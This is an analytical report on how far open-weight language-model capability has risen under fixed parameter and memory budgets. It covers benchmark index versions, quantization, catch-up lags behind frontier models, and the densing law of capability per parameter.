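# The best AI capability achievable under a fixed parameter budget

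## Model size, capability scores and what a size limit means

A language model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. The standard measure of a model's size is its parameter count, usually given in billions, so a 27B model has 27 billion parameters. Larger models have generally been more capable, but developers keep reaching the same capability with fewer parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters. By late 2026, K2 Horizon 3.7B, a model from the Institute of Foundation Models about a thirtieth of that size, had caught up with it. On the Progress Index, a scale of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the smaller model scores 242 (*Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*) and the larger one 240 (*Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*). The question in this report is how capable a model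 can be under a fixed size limit, and how fast that maximum has risen.

A parameter budget is an upper limit on a model's total parameters. For a budget N and a date t, the quantity to track is

C(N, t) = the highest score of any model with at most N parameters released by date t.

C never falls over time, because a record stands until a better model beats it. It also never falls as N grows, because every model that fits a smaller budget fits a larger one, but it can stay flat. In late 2026 C was 242 for a budget of 4B and 306 for a budget of 40B, where the leader is Nanbeige4.3-33B, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. It was still 306 for a budget of 150B, because the best model between 40B and 150B scores only 284.

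The inverse question is how small a model can be and still reach a given score. On the same lists, the smallest models to reach 240, 260 and 300 points had 3.7B, 7B and 27B parameters respectively. These sizes are easier to interpret than C, because halving the number of parameters has a clear meaning, while C is measured in points and nobody knows how much capability a point represents. Studies of capability density, or capability per parameter, therefore convert scores into model sizes before measuring growth.

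The record used throughout this report consists almost entirely of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because developers rarely disclose the size of closed models. The research group Epoch AI lists 25 leading closed models and settings from 2023 to 2025 and has a parameter figure for only one of them, GPT-4. Some company may well have a closed 30B model that beats every open one, so the measured C is a lower bound on the true maximum.

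### Parameters, memory and active parameters

The memory a model needs depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits store each one. The usual format is 16 bits, or two bytes, so a 27B model needs 27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB. Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model needs 27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB. A top gaming card such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so the 16-bit version won't fit, but the 4-bit version will, with room for the working memory that a long conversation takes up.

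This calculation slightly underestimates a model's size. Rounding the parameters can reduce accuracy, so developers often keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, should take 500 GB at 4 bits, but the programmer Willison (2025) pointed to a version that takes 658 GB, a little over 5 bits per parameter.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Much of such a model consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model's size can therefore be given as its total parameters or as its active parameters, the ones it uses to produce each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b has 117B total parameters and about 5B active, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B has 235B total and 22B active (Artificial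 Analysis, 2025). All the experts have to stay in memory because the routing component may pick any of them for the next token, so the total count determines how much memory the model needs. The active count determines the computation per token, which largely determines speed and cost.

"The best model under 40B" is therefore ambiguous, and which model wins depends on how the limit is read. The table applies five limits to the late-2026 scores of open-weight models. The larger models come from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, and the memory figures are calculated with the simple sum above.

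| Limit | Best open-weight model | Progress Index | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40B total | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 | 33B | 33B | 66 GB at 16 bits |
| 40B active | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 324 | 552B | 16B | 276 GB at 4 bits |
| 6B active | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320 | 180B | 6B | 90 GB at 4 bits |
| 16 GB of memory, 16 bits each | K2 Horizon 7B | 263 | 7B | 7B | 14 GB |
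| 16 GB of memory, 4 bits each | Qwen3.8 27B | 303 | 27B | 27B | 13.5 GB |

A limit on active parameters is hardly a size limit at all. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next does less computation per token than K2 Horizon 7B and scores 57 points more, but it needs around 90 GB even at 4 bits. A memory limit, on the other hand, rewards quantization: the same 16 GB holds a 7B model at full precision or a 27B model at 4 bits. (The 303 belongs to a hosted version of Qwen3.8 27B, and a 4-bit copy might do somewhat worse.)

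People who run models at home mostly care about memory, and much commentary uses a memory limit without making that clear. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis called gpt-oss-120b the most intelligent model that runs on a single H100, a data-center chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b the most intelligent that runs on a consumer card (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had released both at roughly 4 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, the larger model would need 234 GB, or three H100s, and it exceeds a 40B parameter budget at any precision.

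A parameter limit also doesn't restrict how much a model reasons before it answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and many let the user choose how much. Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 on the Progress Index with reasoning off and 303 at its highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis plots each model's highest-scoring setting in its charts over time, so "a model's score" here normally means its score at that setting.

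### How the Intelligence Index works

The longest-running of these scores is the Intelligence Index, which condenses a model's results on a set of benchmarks into a number from 0 to 100. It is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth a quarter, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Four benchmarks carry 15% each:

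- AA-Briefcase, a set of business projects that run over several simulated weeks and come with thousands of source files
- FrontierCode 2.0, which has models make changes to real open-source software
- Terminal-Bench-Science, scientific work through a command line
- AA-Omniscience, 3,000 factual questions that reward correct answers and penalize made-up ones

For most of these evaluations, a model's points are its percentage correct multiplied by the evaluation's weight. A model that completes half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, earns 5 points. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase with an Elo rating, as in chess, because it has no percentage correct. Judge models grade the work against checklists and compare pairs of submissions, and the outcomes determine the rating. Artificial Analysis then computes (Elo − 500) / 2000 and limits the result to between 0 and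 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort has a fixed rating of 1000, which becomes 0.25, or 3.75 of the 15 points available. Artificial Analysis chose the 500 and the 2000, and may change them as models improve.

The benchmarks have turned over completely since early 2025.

| Version | In use from | Benchmarks | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | February 2025 | 7 | MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME, MATH-500 |
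| 3.0 | September 2025 | 10 | MATH-500 gone; tests of instruction following, long documents, command-line work and customer support added since 2.0 |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 10 | Office work, factual reliability and research physics replace MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | 9 | Mostly long tasks with tools, plus hard questions in science and general knowledge |

Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) lists the seven tests in version 2. They consisted mostly of exam questions, including multiple choice, competition mathematics and short programming problems. None of the seven is in version 5.0.1, although that version includes HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question successor to one of them, Humanity's Last Exam.

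Artificial Analysis usually dropped a test because leading models had saturated it. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that by the time version 4.0 arrived, GPT-5.2 had scored nearly 97% on AIME 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 90% on MMLU-Pro. Neither test had much room left to separate the leading models. Version 4.1 then gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Three agentic benchmarks made up half the total in the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June.

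### Why scores from different versions do not join up

A model's score changes when the test does, even if the model itself is unaltered, which matters for a record that runs over several years. Google's Gemma 3 27B has 25 points in Epoch AI's table, which uses version 2 of the index (probably 2.1 or 2.2, since the table includes models from August 2025). On version 4 it had 10.3, according to Design for Online's *Google: Gemma 3 27B*, a directory page that copies Artificial Analysis's figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 49 to 24.5 between the same versions, the latter figure from Design for Online's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-20b*. It seems to have gone up slightly in between, since an edit to its model page, Hugging Face's *Add Artificial Analysis evaluations for gpt-oss-20b*, gives 52.1, most likely from version 3. By version 4.1.1 it was down to 15, according to Artificial Analysis's *Qwen3.6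 27B vs gpt-oss-20b*.

The old scores can't be converted to the new ones with a single multiplier or offset, because how far a model's score drops depends on which tests it did well on. Gemma kept 41% of its version 2 score and lost about 15 points, while gpt-oss-20b kept 50% and lost about 25 points. gpt-oss-20b gets 89% on AIME and 78% on LiveCodeBench, and version 4.0 removed both tests.

Scores from different versions are not comparable. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came in, although the best models had not got worse. The problem is worse for small models, because the apparent drop can hide a real gain. Qwen3.6 27B scores 38 on version 4.1.1, while its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scores 20 on version 5.0.2, the slight revision in use by late November 2026.

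Rescoring every old model on the new tests would solve the problem, but it costs money and mostly hasn't happened. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs with their index scores, found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models that had a page at Artificial Analysis in early November. Globaia, which charts the progress of leading models since 2023, stopped using the index that month for the same reason. Even where new scores exist, the old models crowd together at the bottom. Artificial Analysis now gives gpt-oss-120b, a strong model from August 2025, 4 points, so the scale has almost no room to rank the small models that came before it.

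Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across all the firm's evaluations. Item response theory comes from education, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Applied to AI, it estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so two models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale using the results of other models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the same idea to public benchmark results and underlies Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis' Japanese trends page, *AIトレンド*, shows that the firm's trend charts still used version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index in September 2026. By November the firm had switched them to the Progress Index.

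### Why 40 is not twice 20

The ratio between two models' scores depends on the index, so a score of 40 does not mean a model is twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* lists Intelligence Index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model of late 2026, and 20 for Qwen3.8 27B, a ratio of 2.35. On the Progress Index, the same firm's tests of the same two models gave 341 and 303, a ratio of 1.13.

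The ratio between two models' scores on the Intelligence Index depends on how hard the tests are. Adding many easy questions moves both scores toward 100, so the ratio shrinks toward 1. Adding very hard questions moves the weaker model's score toward 0, and the ratio can become arbitrarily large. A model can score zero on these particular tests and still have some ability.

Ratios of Progress Index scores aren't meaningful either, because scales of this kind have no natural zero. Epoch AI says of its own index that absolute values are meaningless by themselves and the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every score would lose no information, but it would shrink Kimi's lead over Qwen from 13% to 3%.

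Differences between scores are more meaningful. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. But when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that we may not be able to tell which picture is right until a theory does for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature.

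Much of the record can be described without ratios or units of capability. Within one version of an index, we can check which of two models scores higher, when a leading model first reached a given score, and when a model under the size limit first matched it. The lag is the time between those two dates, measured in months.

### Who publishes scores by size

Artificial Analysis's page for Gemma 3 27B defines four size classes for open-weight models: tiny (up to 4B), small (4B to 40B), medium (40B to 150B) and large (over 150B). The classes are based on total parameters, so Qwen3.8-Flash-Next counts as large despite having only 6B active parameters. Unlike a 150B budget, the medium class excludes models under 40B, so the best model under 150B may be in the small class, as it was in late 2026.

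The firm publishes current scores for each class, and its open-source comparison page charts the Progress Index by size over time. That chart is the closest thing to an official record of C. The free highlights editions of the firm's 2025 reports, such as *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025), do not include a table of records by size limit.

The most useful list for 2024 and 2025 is Epoch AI's, which gives Artificial Analysis's scores, release dates and parameter counts for open models that fit on one gaming graphics card. The list is limited by memory, not parameter count, but its largest models have about 33B parameters. A 40B model at 4 bits takes 20 GB and would fit on the same card, so in practice Epoch AI's limit and the upper limit of the "small" class allow much the same models.

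## The best scores reached under each size limit since 2024

On version 2 of the Intelligence Index, the best score for a model under 40B parameters rose from 13 in April 2024 to 53 in July 2025. The table shows the best score to date under three parameter budgets, calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's list. Each row is a month in which at least one of these best scores rose.

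| Date | New record holder | Best under 40B | Best under 15B | Best under 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Phi-3 Medium (14B), Llama 3 8B | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 20 | 13 | 9 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B | 26 | 19 | 19 |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 (15B) | 32 | 28 | 19 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen 32B and 14B | 41 | 38 | 19 |
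| March 2025 | QwQ-32B | 48 | 38 | 19 |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 14B | 48 | 45 | 19 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek R1 0528 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 32B (51), then Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 53 | 45 | 42 |

Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its large R1 model to train a 32B model that scored 41. In May, it used the same method to train an 8.2B model, about a quarter of the size, that scored 42.

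From November 2024 on, every model that set a new record under the 40B limit was a reasoning model. The best small model without reasoning was Mistral Small 3.2, which scored 32 in June 2025, only six points more than Qwen2.5 32B had scored nine months earlier.

The 15B and 8B columns are less reliable than the 40B column because many of the smaller models have no index score. Qwen2.5 14B, from September 2024, has none, though it beat Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro by 64% to 48%. EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, from March 2025, also has none, but it got 62.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. That is slightly more than the model that took the 8B record ten weeks later, so the jump in the 8B record from 19 to 42 was probably less sudden than it looks.

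The 40B column also seems to contradict the claim Willison quoted that gpt-oss-20b was the best model for a consumer card. That model scored 49, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 had scored 53 a week earlier. The explanation is probably precision, since OpenAI had already quantized its model, while Qwen's takes about 60 GB at 16 bits and fits on a consumer card only after quantization.

### How long small models take to catch up

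OpenAI's o1 reached 52 on December 5, 2024. No model under 40B parameters matched it until Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 scored 53 on July 29, 2025, a lag of 7.8 months. The lag can be calculated the same way for three earlier leading models.

| Leading model | Score | Released | First match under 40B | Released | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 24 | February 29, 2024 | Qwen2.5 32B (26) | September 17, 2024 | 6.6 months |
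| GPT-4o | 30 | May 13, 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview (32) | November 28, 2024 | 6.5 months |
| o1-mini | 43 | September 12, 2024 | QwQ-32B (48) | March 6, 2025 | 5.8 months |
| o1 | 52 | December 5, 2024 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 (53) | July 29, 2025 | 7.8 months |

These lags average 6.7 months. Epoch AI got 6.3 months for the same index by a different method. It fitted one straight line to the scores of the best leading models against their release dates and another to those of the best models that fit on a gaming card. It then took the average distance between the lines. It found similar lags on GPQA Diamond (7.4 months) and MMLU-Pro (7.3 months), but this agreement is weak support for the estimate because both tests were part of the index. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the lag was 12.4 months.

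Small models were catching up with leading models on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points a year compared with 80 for leading models. Small models took 16 months to pass GPT-4 Preview's November 2023 rating, and about nine months to pass Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 rating.

Epoch AI also raised its size limit from 28B to 40B parameters when NVIDIA's RTX 5090 came out. It assumed that a model needs 0.54 bytes per parameter, plus 6.6 GiB (gibibytes, slightly larger than gigabytes) of working memory for an 8,000-token conversation and 2 GiB of overhead. That gives a ceiling of about 27B on the older RTX 4090 and 40B on the RTX 5090. Part of Epoch AI's small-model trend therefore reflects the new card's larger memory. With a limit of 28B throughout, Phi-4 would have been the first to match Claude 3 Opus, after 9.4 months instead of 6.6. Matching o1-mini would have taken 7.5 months instead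 of 5.8, and no model on the list would have matched o1 by early August 2025.

The 40B ceiling is also high for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that a 20,000-token output needs 15 GiB of working memory, and by the same arithmetic, an RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25B parameters.

### Records in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times in 2026, so the record comes in pieces. These are the main scores for models with about 40B parameters or fewer. (Qwen4-35B-A3B is a doubtful case.)

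| Model | Released | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1.1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 10 | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 24 | 15 | |
| Qwen3.5 27B | early 2026 | 42 | | |
| Qwen3.6 27B | April 2026 | 46 | 38 | |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | | 52 | 20 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | | | 25 |

In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matching GPT-5 at medium effort. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low effort. Models under 32B parameters therefore reached these levels within about eight months of GPT-5's release in August 2025, although medium is not GPT-5's highest setting. By then, the leading models scored 57.

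Qwen3.8 27B followed on August 14 with 52 points. The cloud provider Qubrid reports that this score is from version 4.1.1 of the index and that the previous model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38, so Alibaba gained 14 points in under four months without adding parameters. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the same score at maximum effort. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, with 1.7 trillion, scored one point higher.

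By a rough estimate, the best small model in mid-2026 was at least four months behind the leaders, and not much further behind than the best open model of any size. Qwen3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 in August. A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs each record-setting open model with the first closed model at its level, and it pairs GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, from 3.4 months earlier. GPT-5.4 was already on Artificial Analysis's list by April 13.

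Version 5, released on October 27, has much harder tests, and Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on it. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, lists the same score for Nanbeige4.3-33B and Inkling 2 Mini. It lists 25 for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, and calls this the highest score of any model under 150B.

It is debatable whether Qwen4-35B-A3B belongs under a 40B limit. Its page from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 57B parameters. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* breaks these down into the 35B in the name, about 20B of n-gram embeddings (stored vectors for short runs of tokens) and 2B for predicting several tokens at once. The total is over the limit, so the best score under 40B stays at 20. According to the news report's headline, the model runs in 18 GB of memory, but that figure seems to leave out the other 22B parameters, since 35B take about that much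 at 4 bits.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58, when version 5 launched (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The best model under 40B is therefore 38 points behind, or 33 if Qwen4-35B-A3B counts. The gap may be larger now because OpenAI has replaced GPT-6 Astra, which has a score of 57 on Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page, with a newer release. The gap can't yet be expressed in months because too few older leading models have a score on version 5.

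The best version 5 score under 15B is 11. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) puts that model on the frontier of score against total parameters, so no open model of its size or smaller scores higher. The Progress Index distinguishes better between models of 8B and below. Artificial Analysis reports Progress Index scores of 263 for K2 Horizon 7B and 254 for Gemma 4 31B, so by November a 7B model had overtaken the 31B model that matched GPT-5 (low) in April.

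Models with 4B parameters or fewer, small enough for a phone, made little progress for about a year and then improved quickly. According to Design for Online's *Qwen3 4B 2507 (Reasoning)* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3 4B 2507, released in summer 2025, scored 18.2 in May 2026, when version 4.0 was in use. In July it was still one of the top two in Artificial Analysis' *Comparación de modelos de IA muy pequeños con pesos abiertos (≤4B)*.

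Then in September the Chinese group OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6B parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 23 on version 4.1.1 and 15 on version 4.2. On version 4.2, the next best model under 4B scored 11, and Qwen3.5 9B, which is more than three times as large as MiniCPM5-2B, scored an estimated 15. By November K2 Horizon 3.7B had passed MiniCPM5-2B on the Progress Index, by 242 to 221. Qwen3 4B 2507 ranks fourth on that Artificial Analysis list, with a score between 191 and 216, so the record has risen by 26 to 51 points since summer 2025.

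### The best model on a 128 GB laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, limits memory instead of parameters. The limit is 128 GB, the amount in the most expensive MacBook Pro from May 2024 to May 2026. For five dates in that period, the article picks the best open-weight model that fits in that memory after quantization and produces at least five tokens per second. All the scores are on version 4.0.

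| Date | Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 47 |

The article describes the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but that figure, like any ratio of index scores, depends on the choice of tests. The score rose both because models got better and because the laptop could hold four times as many parameters. Mixtures of experts made such large models fast enough, and heavier quantization made them fit. DeepSeek V4 Flash takes 81 GB with most of its parameters stored at about 2 bits each.

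The March 2025 entry must be too low. Anyone who could run Qwen 2.5 72B in October could still run it in March, so the entry should be at least 16. It also leaves out QwQ-32B, which came out that month and is well under the size limit. QwQ-32B can't have scored more than 22 on version 4.0, because Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives 22 as the best score of any open model in spring 2025. The correct entry is between 16 and 22, which makes the following jump to 33 smaller but doesn't change the first and last entries in the series.

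The final entry has a different weakness, which is that the scores come from hosted models at full precision. The article estimates that a 4-bit copy loses one to three points and the 2-bit mix slightly more. Qwen3.6 27B scores 46, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and takes 15 GB at 4 bits. On an actual laptop, Qwen may well have been the better model, in which case the other 113 GB did not raise the best achievable score.

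### Are small models tuned to the tests?

In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), Epoch AI concluded from its lag study that whatever leading models can do will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. This follows only if models that match a leading model's score also match its abilities. Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for specific benchmarks, so the real-world lag may be somewhat longer.

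One way to check is to rescore old models on new tests. On version 2 of the Artificial Analysis index, QwQ-32B scored 48 in March 2025, one point more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, which had come out ten days earlier. On version 4.0, Artificial Analysis gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35 and the best open model of that spring 22. If the firm rescored QwQ-32B too, QwQ-32B is at least 13 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the new tests. The first small model to pass 35 seems to have come from the Qwen3.5 family, whose 35B version scores 37 and appeared in hosted form on February 25, 2026, a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

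Tuning could explain this, but so could the change of tests, since a small model may be worse at the office work and factual questions in version 4.0. LM Arena voters, who write their own questions, also rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet higher, at 1385 to 1336.

Version 5 of the index brought a similar shift. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, and Artificial Analysis found that the gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. That open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the shift can't be limited to small models.

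Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model completes 79.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, so no model could beat it there by more than about 20 points. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 it completes 5.6%, about 61 points behind the leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 67%. The model may have been tuned to the older version, or that version may have become too easy to separate it from stronger models. A version 5 score for GPT-5.6 Luna, which was level with Qwen3.8 27B in August, would help distinguish these explanations.

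There is better evidence that small models' progress is real. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 ten weeks after Qwen3.8 27B came out and keeps its tasks private, so Alibaba can't have trained on them. Qwen3.8 27B scores 14.9% on the benchmark, about a third of Claude Opus 5.5's 46%. Across version 5 as a whole, Qwen3.8 27B has 20 points, while gpt-oss-120b, a year older and more than four times as large, has 4. Epoch AI's capability index, which uses a different set of benchmarks, also rated a small model highly. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* page ranks that model 28th of 165 at its release. Tuning may well make small models' lag behind leading models look shorter than it is, but it can't account for most of the gain since 2025.

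## The densing law: how fast capability per parameter has grown

A team at Tsinghua University, working with the startup ModelBest, measured the growth of capability per parameter by converting benchmark scores into model sizes. The team's densing law holds that the highest capability density among open models grows exponentially. Its December 2024 preprint, with Xiao Chaojun as first author, estimated from 29 models that density doubles about every 3.3 months. The November 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models. It gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

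### From a benchmark score to a number of parameters

Density compares a model with a family of reference models that share one design and differ in size. If a 4B model does as well as a 12B reference model would, its effective parameter size is 12B and its density is 12 / 4 = 3. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition. The team trained only small reference models, from about 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used two fitted curves to estimate how larger ones, such as the 12B one, would do.

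One curve relates size to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case the test items of the benchmarks. Loss falls as the number of parameters N or the number of training tokens D grows:

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

The other curve relates loss to benchmark score. Scores stay near the guessing level while loss is high, then climb steeply and flatten out near the maximum, so the team fitted an S-shaped curve. In slightly simplified notation, it is

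S = d + c / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

where d is roughly the score from guessing, d + c is the highest possible score, m is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Models with a few million parameters can do little more than guess on most of these tests, so the team fitted this curve to larger models of its own, including training checkpoints.

To find the effective size of a model with score S, we run both curves backward. The second gives the loss that corresponds to the score:

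L* = m + (1/k)·ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

The first then gives the size at which a reference model, trained on a fixed amount of data D₀, would have that loss:

N_eff = (a / (L* − b·D₀^(−β)))^(1/α)

Density is N_eff / N, where N is the model's actual parameter count. The team used five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles), MATH, and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP.

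The last step is to take the highest density reached by each date, ρ_max, and fit a straight line to its logarithm:

ln ρ_max = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023. One version of the preprint has A = 0.0073, which means density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The fit has an R² of 0.912, so the line accounts for 91% of the variation. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, and Gemma 2 9B, released 16 months later, had a density of about 3. That is at least a 30-fold rise, or 4.9 doublings, so each doubling took 3.3 months or a little less.

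The R² is less impressive than it looks, because records can only go up and a rising line will usually fit such a series well.

### What a 3.5-month doubling would mean

If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves in the same time. Over a year it falls by a factor of 2^(12/3.5), or about 11. A 2.5B model should then match what takes 27B parameters today. In terms of the best score C under a budget N, the law predicts that

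C(N, t + 3.5 months) = C(2N, t)

Waiting 3.5 months raises achievable capability as much as doubling the parameter budget. The yearly growth factor in capability per parameter is sensitive to small changes in the doubling time. It is about 12 if the doubling time is 3.3 months and 14 if it is 95 days.

Computing power per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. Combining this with the densing law, the team calculated that the effective size of the best model a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. Nearly nine-tenths of that growth would come from better models and the rest from better chips. On MMLU alone, the team found that density grew about 50% faster after ChatGPT's release, and attributed this to more investment and more good small open models.

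Compressing a large model usually did not make it denser. Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which Meta made by cutting down and distilling Llama 3.1 8B, were less dense than the original. Of the compressed models the team tested, only Gemma 2 9B was denser than the larger model behind it. The team suspects that developers trained the others too little after shrinking them. DeepSeek's distilled models set index records in 2025, but they learned from the outputs of a reasoning model. The team tested only base models, which have had no such further training.

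### Checking the rate against pairs of models

A simpler way to estimate the rate is to find a small model that matches an older, larger one. The best-known example comes from Stanford's AI Index. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022 had 540 billion parameters, and that by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion could do it. The models are Google's PaLM and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released 24 months apart. Their size ratio is 142, or 7.2 doublings, which gives 3.4 months per doubling.

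The agreement with the densing law is mostly luck. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that PaLM was undertrained for its size, so a better-trained model could have reached the same score with far fewer parameters. DeepMind's Chinchilla had already done so with 70 billion parameters, scoring 67.5% on MMLU in March 2022. Starting from Chinchilla, the same calculation gives 5.9 months per doubling.

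The table does this for several pairs, using index scores from the previous sections for the later ones.

| Earlier model | Later model | Scores | Size ratio | Months apart | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | both over 60% on MMLU | 142 | 24 | 3.4 |
| Chinchilla 70B | Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 67.5% and 69% on MMLU | 18 | 25 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | R1 0528 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 20 and 42, Intelligence Index 2 | 3.3 | 11 | 6.4 |
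| Qwen2.5 32B | R1 0528 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 26 and 42, Intelligence Index 2 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | R1 0528 distilled into Qwen3 8B | 41 and 42, Intelligence Index 2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 240 and 242, Progress Index | 32 | 13 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | K2 Horizon 7B | 254 and 263, Progress Index | 4.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 |

Three of these rows end with the same 8B model, but their times range from 2.1 to 6.4 months. That model scored 42, passing the thresholds of 20, 26 and 41 at once, so the rate depends on which threshold we pick. An unscored 8B model may well have passed 20 sooner, which would shorten the longest of the three times.

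The 2026 rows suggest that progress has been faster than the law. Google released Gemma 4 31B on April 2, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, released K2 Horizon on September 3. At 3.5 months per doubling, the 4.4-fold reduction in size should have taken about seven and a half months, but it took five. Part of the apparent gain is due to Gemma's inefficiency, since Qwen3.5 27B was already out, had fewer parameters and scored three points higher on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

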